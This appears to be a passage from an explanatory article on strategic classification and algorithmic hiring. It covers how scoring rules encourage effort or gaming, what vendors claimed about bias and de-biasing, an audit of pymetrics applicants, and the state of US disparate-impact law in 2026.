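So the result that linear scores are enough does not carry over to a varied group. Alon and colleagues also constructed groups of any size in which a linear score can get only one person to spend all their effort on the wanted action, while a nonlinear score gets everyone to do so. Finding the monotone score that works for the most people is NP-hard in general. This matters for hiring because applicants differ in training and free time, and an employer usually has to score them all the same way.

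### What the evaluator has to know

The evaluator in the model knows every conversion rate, including those for cheating, and knows which actions are improvements. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) point out that this is knowledge of cause and effect, which employers often lack. A software company may notice that good programmers contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, rewarding it will produce better applicants. If good programmers just like to contribute, rewarding it will produce more contributions but no more skill.

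Miller and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, anyone with a reliable method for designing scores that reward improvement could use it to discover what causes what. Suppose two quantities are related and people can change only the first. If the method finds a score that improves the second, the first must be a cause of the second. If the method shows that no such score exists, the second causes the first. Experiments can settle such questions, but observational data in general cannot.

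A feature can reward improvement even if it doesn't cause the quality the evaluator wants. For example, a test mark doesn't cause learning, but it can reward learning if studying is the easiest way to raise it. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same effect.

### Pass marks and uncertainty

Kleinberg and Raghavan let the score take any value, so a higher score is always worth having. Many employers only pass or reject applicants, which gives someone who would pass anyway no reason to do more, whatever the weights. For people below the pass mark, the classroom weights still favor studying over cheating if each extra hour of an activity adds the same number of points. With equal weights and the original rates, a student who needs 10 more points can get them with 5 hours of studying or about 6.7 hours of cheating.

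*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) analyzes pass marks in more detail. In its model, people look for the easiest way to pass, and changing one feature can change others. A doctor, for instance, may prefer that patients lower their cholesterol through diet rather than medication, although both reduce the risk of heart disease.

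Efthymiou and colleagues found that when the evaluator wants to encourage improvement in more than one feature, the set of suitable classifiers is not convex, so a blend of two classifiers that work may not work itself. Kleinberg and Raghavan had found the same difficulty in their own model when the evaluator wants to encourage several actions. This makes it hard to find a rule that both encourages the right effort and predicts performance accurately. The problem is easier when the evaluator wants to encourage only one feature or action.

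Efthymiou and colleagues also considered people who are unsure how the classifier works. Such people put more effort into features that they expect to matter a lot and are fairly certain about, which may not be the ones the evaluator wants them to improve. So a secret rule can misdirect honest effort as well as gaming, in addition to leaking and favoring insiders.

### Do people choose the best plan?

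The model assumes that people divide their effort perfectly. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) tested something close to this in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*. They asked 100 people to advise a relative on preparing a college application. Each participant had 10 hours to divide among two or four features, such as a résumé and a cover letter, and saw a chart of how much each one counted. The first four hours on a feature added 5 points each, the next four added 2.5 each, and each further hour added 1.

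When the features had similar weights, 21 of 27 people found a best plan if there were two features, and 14 of 25 did if there were four. When the weights were unequal, only 5 of 24 people found one with two features, and 1 of 24 with four. People typically spent too little time on the most important feature. In the hardest version, 18 of the 24 people spent time on a feature that was not worth any.

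This is evidence that people don't optimize perfectly, even in a short exercise that shows them the weights. It doesn't show whether people would choose gaming over improvement, since the participants had no way to cheat. For the classroom, it suggests choosing weights well inside the workable range. If the test and homework count equally, a student who misjudges the weights will still study unless they think either one counts for more than two-thirds.

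### How applicants respond to AI

The following studies illustrate parts of the model, but none directly tests the theorem. A direct test would involve announcing different weights to different groups and recording how much each group studied and cheated.

Cover letters show what can happen when a conversion rate changes. Tailoring a letter to a job once took an applicant time, and AI can now do it in seconds. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the hiring platform Freelancer.com, which gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Access to the tool made letters more closely tailored. After it arrived, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers relied more on applicants' work histories. In the model's terms, employers put less weight on a feature that had become too easy to raise.

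This may hurt good applicants. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same platform to simulate a market in which employers learn nothing about ability from written applications. Compared with the market before AI writing tools, employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on the economic model behind the simulation, and the loss could be smaller if employers found other good evidence of ability.

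Applicants also react to what they believe about the evaluator. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college and learned that either an AI or a person would assess them. Asked how analytically they would approach a task, those facing the AI averaged 6.00 on a 7-point scale, and those facing a person averaged 5.59. Participants expected an AI to value analytical thinking more. In a field trial on the freelancing site Upwork, 278 applicants rated themselves on a scale from intuitive to analytical. The averages were 4.41 for an AI assessor and 4.02 for a human one, though the researchers could not guarantee random assignment.

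The people in these studies described themselves differently, which takes almost no effort and adds no skill, so it looks more like gaming than improvement. But nobody told them how the assessor would weigh their answers, so the results reflect what they believed about a hidden rule rather than how they would respond to a published one.

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, measured actual work, though by online workers rather than job applicants. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, telling some that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the others that a human would. Both groups were given the same criteria, and each caption ranked in the top 30% for its image earned a $1 bonus. Captions written for ChatGPT were longer (251 characters on average, against 229) but took less time to write. Among captions of the same length, those written for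 ChatGPT were worse by 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations, depending on who graded them. Workers judged by ChatGPT were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, a rise of about 10 percentage points. The effort model does not account for the possibility that the choice of evaluator can change how people work even when the stated criteria stay the same.

The model also leaves out the choice not to apply. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment in which requiring applicants for technology jobs to record an interview evaluated by AI reduced the share who continued their applications by about 53%. Women and the best-qualified applicants were especially likely to drop out.

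## What hiring-algorithm vendors claimed about bias, and what removing it means

In their 2019 survey of 18 vendors, Raghavan and colleagues examined the companies' claims but did not test their products. They say the survey is not an exposé, because many of the companies exist to offer something fairer than ordinary hiring.

### What the vendors said

Fourteen of the 18 vendors had 50 or fewer employees. Eleven sold questionnaires, six analyzed video and six used games, and some offered more than one type. A company called 8 and Above profiled applicants on more than 60 traits from a short video and combined them into a single score for each client.

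Fifteen vendors mentioned bias, though some meant only the bias of human recruiters. Seven discussed disparate impact or compliance with the law, and three of those (HireVue, pymetrics and PredictiveHire) named the four-fifths rule. Every vendor that made a concrete commitment about fairness promised similar selection rates for different groups.

Some vendors said their assessments produced similar scores for all groups without any adjustment. Koru, which measured seven traits such as "grit" and "presence," reported that its assessment had shown no bias against women or minorities in any panel since 2015. (A table in the survey lists this statement under pymetrics, but the survey's text and the report it cites show that it was Koru's.) Other vendors checked their models for disparities and tried to remove any they found.

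The vendors published much less about validity. Raghavan and colleagues found information about it from only five vendors, two of which said only that they had validated their products. Good&Co published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questionnaire, but nothing similar for the algorithm that used the answers to recommend people for "culture fit." HireVue advertised a "highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment," but the researchers found no validation evidence on its site.

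### Choosing what to predict

Eight vendors built assessments from data on a client's past and current employees. The client usually chose the performance measure the model should predict, and employees then took the assessment so that the vendor could link their answers to that measure.

This method can learn only from people the company hired. If a firm has always hired talkative salespeople, its records may show which of them sell the most, but not how quiet applicants would have done. The employees who agree to take the assessment may also differ from the applicants who take it later.

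pymetrics took an even more direct route from current employees to future ones. According to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, it took at least 50 of a client's employees in a role and trained a model to distinguish the way they played its games from the way random people in its database played. Applicants who played like the employees got high scores. Such a model can reward traits that have nothing to do with doing the job well. If a firm's best and worst salespeople are all competitive, competitiveness will still set them apart from the random players and raise an applicant's score.

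A vendor can avoid relying on one client's records by selling a ready-made assessment based on records from many employers. The vendor then has more data on a wider range of people, but the assessment may fit a particular job badly. Raghavan and colleagues don't think either approach is always better, and they note that human recruiters also rely on subjective reviews and look for people who resemble the current staff.

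### Features that nobody can explain

Traditional test designers started from research linking a trait to performance, whereas machine learning can start from thousands of measurements and keep whatever correlates with the target. If a model links the cadence of an applicant's voice to performance and nobody can say why, the correlation may not last. Cadence may also be an indirect measure of race, sex or health.

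Facial analysis was the most disputed example in 2019. Researchers had found that the error rates of several commercial systems differed by race and sex, and a review of the evidence cast doubt on whether anyone can reliably infer emotions from facial expressions, particularly across cultures. Vendors often bought the technology from other companies and could not examine it thoroughly. Illinois passed a law that year requiring employers to tell applicants about AI analysis of their video interviews and get their consent, though it was unclear what would happen to applicants who refused.

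HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped using facial analysis, its most criticized feature, in its assessments. It said that its analysis of applicants' language had improved so much that the visual data added little accuracy. HireVue still scored what applicants said.

### How vendors remove a disparity

Raghavan and colleagues found several vendors describing much the same procedure:

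1. Train a model to predict the target.
2. Run it on a test group and compare selection rates by race and sex.
3. If the rates differ too much, find the features most closely correlated with group membership, and remove them or reduce their weight.
4. Train the model again and repeat the test until the rates are close enough.

The vendor does this before real applicants use the assessment. It needs to know the race and sex of the people in its data, but the finished model doesn't take either as an input. Two applicants with identical answers therefore get identical scores, which is how vendors try to avoid disparate treatment.

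HireVue and pymetrics said that removing features could greatly reduce disparities with little loss of accuracy. This is plausible when a model has many overlapping features, but the removed features may contain useful information. Suppose planning and reaction time both matter for a job, and women in the test group react more slowly on average. One woman scores 6 for planning and 5 for reaction time, and another scores 7 and 1. The first has the higher total, 11 to 8. If the vendor drops reaction time to raise women's selection rate, the second woman ranks above the first, even though the first is the stronger candidate.

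*Within-group scoring* avoids this problem. The vendor keeps every feature but reports each score as a percentile within the applicant's own group, and the employer takes, say, the top 10% of each group. This equalizes selection rates and preserves the ranking within each group. In theory, it can be the most accurate way to equalize the rates. It would also suit the committee in Kleinberg and Raghavan's selection model, which ranks minority applicants correctly among themselves and errs only when comparing them with the majority.

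The US Employment Service used this method for the General Aptitude Test Battery, which it had developed in the 1940s. It reported separate percentiles for Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everyone else. The Justice Department challenged the practice in 1986 as disparate treatment. A National Academy of Sciences study recommended keeping it because the test would otherwise wrongly reject minority applicants more often. But Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Vendors therefore have to use methods that don't consider an applicant's group during scoring, though these may be less accurate.

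### Could de-biasing become a legal duty?

When selection rates are similar across groups, it is hard for a plaintiff to begin a disparate impact case, and the employer doesn't have to prove under the Uniform Guidelines that its test is valid. The employer may still want to know whether the test works, but checking becomes a business decision.

Raghavan and colleagues argue that inexpensive de-biasing could also change the last stage of a lawsuit, when the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative. Finding one was once slow and costly, but a vendor whose model has many features can produce and compare many versions at almost no expense. If one version is nearly as accurate and has a smaller disparity, a plaintiff can argue that the employer should have used it. In practice, employers would then have a legal duty to de-bias, even if their original model was valid. As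 far as the researchers knew, nobody had yet tested the legality of these techniques in court.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Raghavan, Barocas and Benjamin Laufer argue that a purely numerical definition of a better alternative is unreliable if nobody can test the models on fresh data. Someone who already knows how past applicants turned out can build a model that looks accurate and fair on those records but does no better on new applicants. So they think the legal standard must also depend on what an employer could reasonably have been expected to find. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on the search for alternatives, but give evidence that these limits are weak.

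### Equal selection rates can hide unequal accuracy

Raghavan and colleagues object to relying on the four-fifths rule mainly because it cannot detect *differential validity*, a difference between groups in how well an assessment ranks their members. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that half of each group could do well. A test passes 50 men, of whom 45 could do the job, and 50 women, of whom only 25 could. The selection rates are identical, yet the test is no better than a coin toss for women, and it rejects 25 capable women and 5 capable men. Removing features can even cause this problem if those features were the best predictors of women's performance.

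A claim of equal selection rates also applies only to the people on whom the vendor tested the model. Results for recent graduates seeking sales jobs in Michigan may not hold for warehouse applicants in New York who left high school early. Employers often don't record characteristics such as sexual orientation, and without that data a vendor can't compare selection rates. The four-fifths rule treats people as either selected or rejected, while some products rank them. Two groups can pass at the same rate even if one group fills the bottom of the list and recruiters never reach them.

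Raghavan and colleagues therefore recommend that vendors disclose more, check for differential validity as well as disparate impact, and consider whether each feature belongs in the model. They suggest that regulators may need to revise the standards for validity, because a model can predict performance using an ethically unacceptable correlation. They also want vendors to explore de-biasing and the EEOC to explain how the law applies to it.

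### What happened to 3.4 million applicants

pymetrics later gave outsiders the kind of access that the 2019 survey lacked. In 2021, researchers led by Christo Wilson, in a study that pymetrics funded, inspected seven of its models. They confirmed that the company constrained those models during training to avoid disparate impact, as Bommasani and colleagues report.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined what happened to real applicants, using data from December 2018 to December 2022 on about 4.2 million applications from 3.37 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research. Its models recommended an average of 58% of a position's applicants, and the researchers treated the rest as rejected because a human reviewer was unlikely to consider them further.

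With all positions pooled, every group satisfied the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics' own researchers had found. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because the Guidelines apply the rule job by job. The table counts a position as flagged for a group if it failed the rule for that group and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

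| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Share of the white rate | Positions tested | Positions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 100% | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 97% | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 91% | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 90% | 772 | 10.6% |

About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions flagged for their own group. If the models had recommended them at the highest group's rate, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

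Pooling results across models can hide even extreme disparities. If a vendor's models recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall recommendation rates for men and women could still be equal.

The results don't contradict the 2021 audit, which looked at how pymetrics trained seven models and not at how all of them performed in use. A model may satisfy the rule on a vendor's test group and break it when different people apply, as Raghavan and colleagues had warned. Bommasani and colleagues did not establish whether this caused the disparities they found. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the true number of affected applicants is probably higher. The researchers had no measure of job performance, so they could not test validity or differential validity, or say whether a less discriminatory model was available. The disparities alone therefore don't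 show that any employer broke the law.

The study also examined *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan had analyzed it in a theoretical paper in 2021. pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor session could count against them at several companies. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. If each applicant had an independent 50% chance at each position, about 0.1% would be recommended for none. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate in their own comparison, and also found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

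Some of that excess may reflect real differences between applicants, because employers who decide separately would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies. But that experiment used résumés designed to be about equally appealing, so it could not measure how often employers who decide separately reject the same weak applicants.

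To find out whether rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics score 939 people on 495 models. Each person got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But if people applied only for positions connected to their original choices by shared applicants, they would need about 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

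### The law in December 2026

Federal policy has moved away from the rules that the vendors designed their products to satisfy. A 2025 executive order rejected much of disparate impact liability. In a June 2026 opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel objected that the Guidelines press employers to make decisions based on race. In the department's view, an employer need only show that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose, and a plaintiff must show that an equally effective alternative exists.

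The opinion also undermines the argument for a duty to de-bias. It holds that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. On that reading, a vendor could break the law by removing a feature to raise one race's selection rate. The opinion relies partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 against New Haven for discarding a promotion exam because of its racial results. But the Court also said in *Ricci* that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it fairly for people of every race. Vendors can argue that de-biasing a model before anyone applies is this kind of design.

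The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a related case about selective middle schools in Maryland. The justices will consider whether people who say a race-neutral policy targeted them must show that it disproportionately harmed their group (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). If the Court does not require this, challenges to de-biasing could become easier, although a ruling on public schools would not settle the question for private employers.

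The Justice Department's opinion does not repeal Title VII. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing the Guidelines, effective January 2027, but does not appear to have published one by early December. Withdrawal would leave employers liable while removing the government's instructions for proving that a test is valid. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, defends disparate impact law as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that the law rightly judges any screening tool by whether it measures what the job requires.

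New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring tools for bias and to publish a summary of the results. It does not require the tools to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Employers also have discretion to decide whether the law covers them, which Bommasani and colleagues say has limited its effect. The city's guidance appears to let auditors pool data from many employers, the same method that hid the disparities at pymetrics.

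In 2019, Raghavan and colleagues could assume that legal responsibility for hiring decisions fell on employers. *Mobley v. Workday* may extend that responsibility to vendors. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the judge let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The judge did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.
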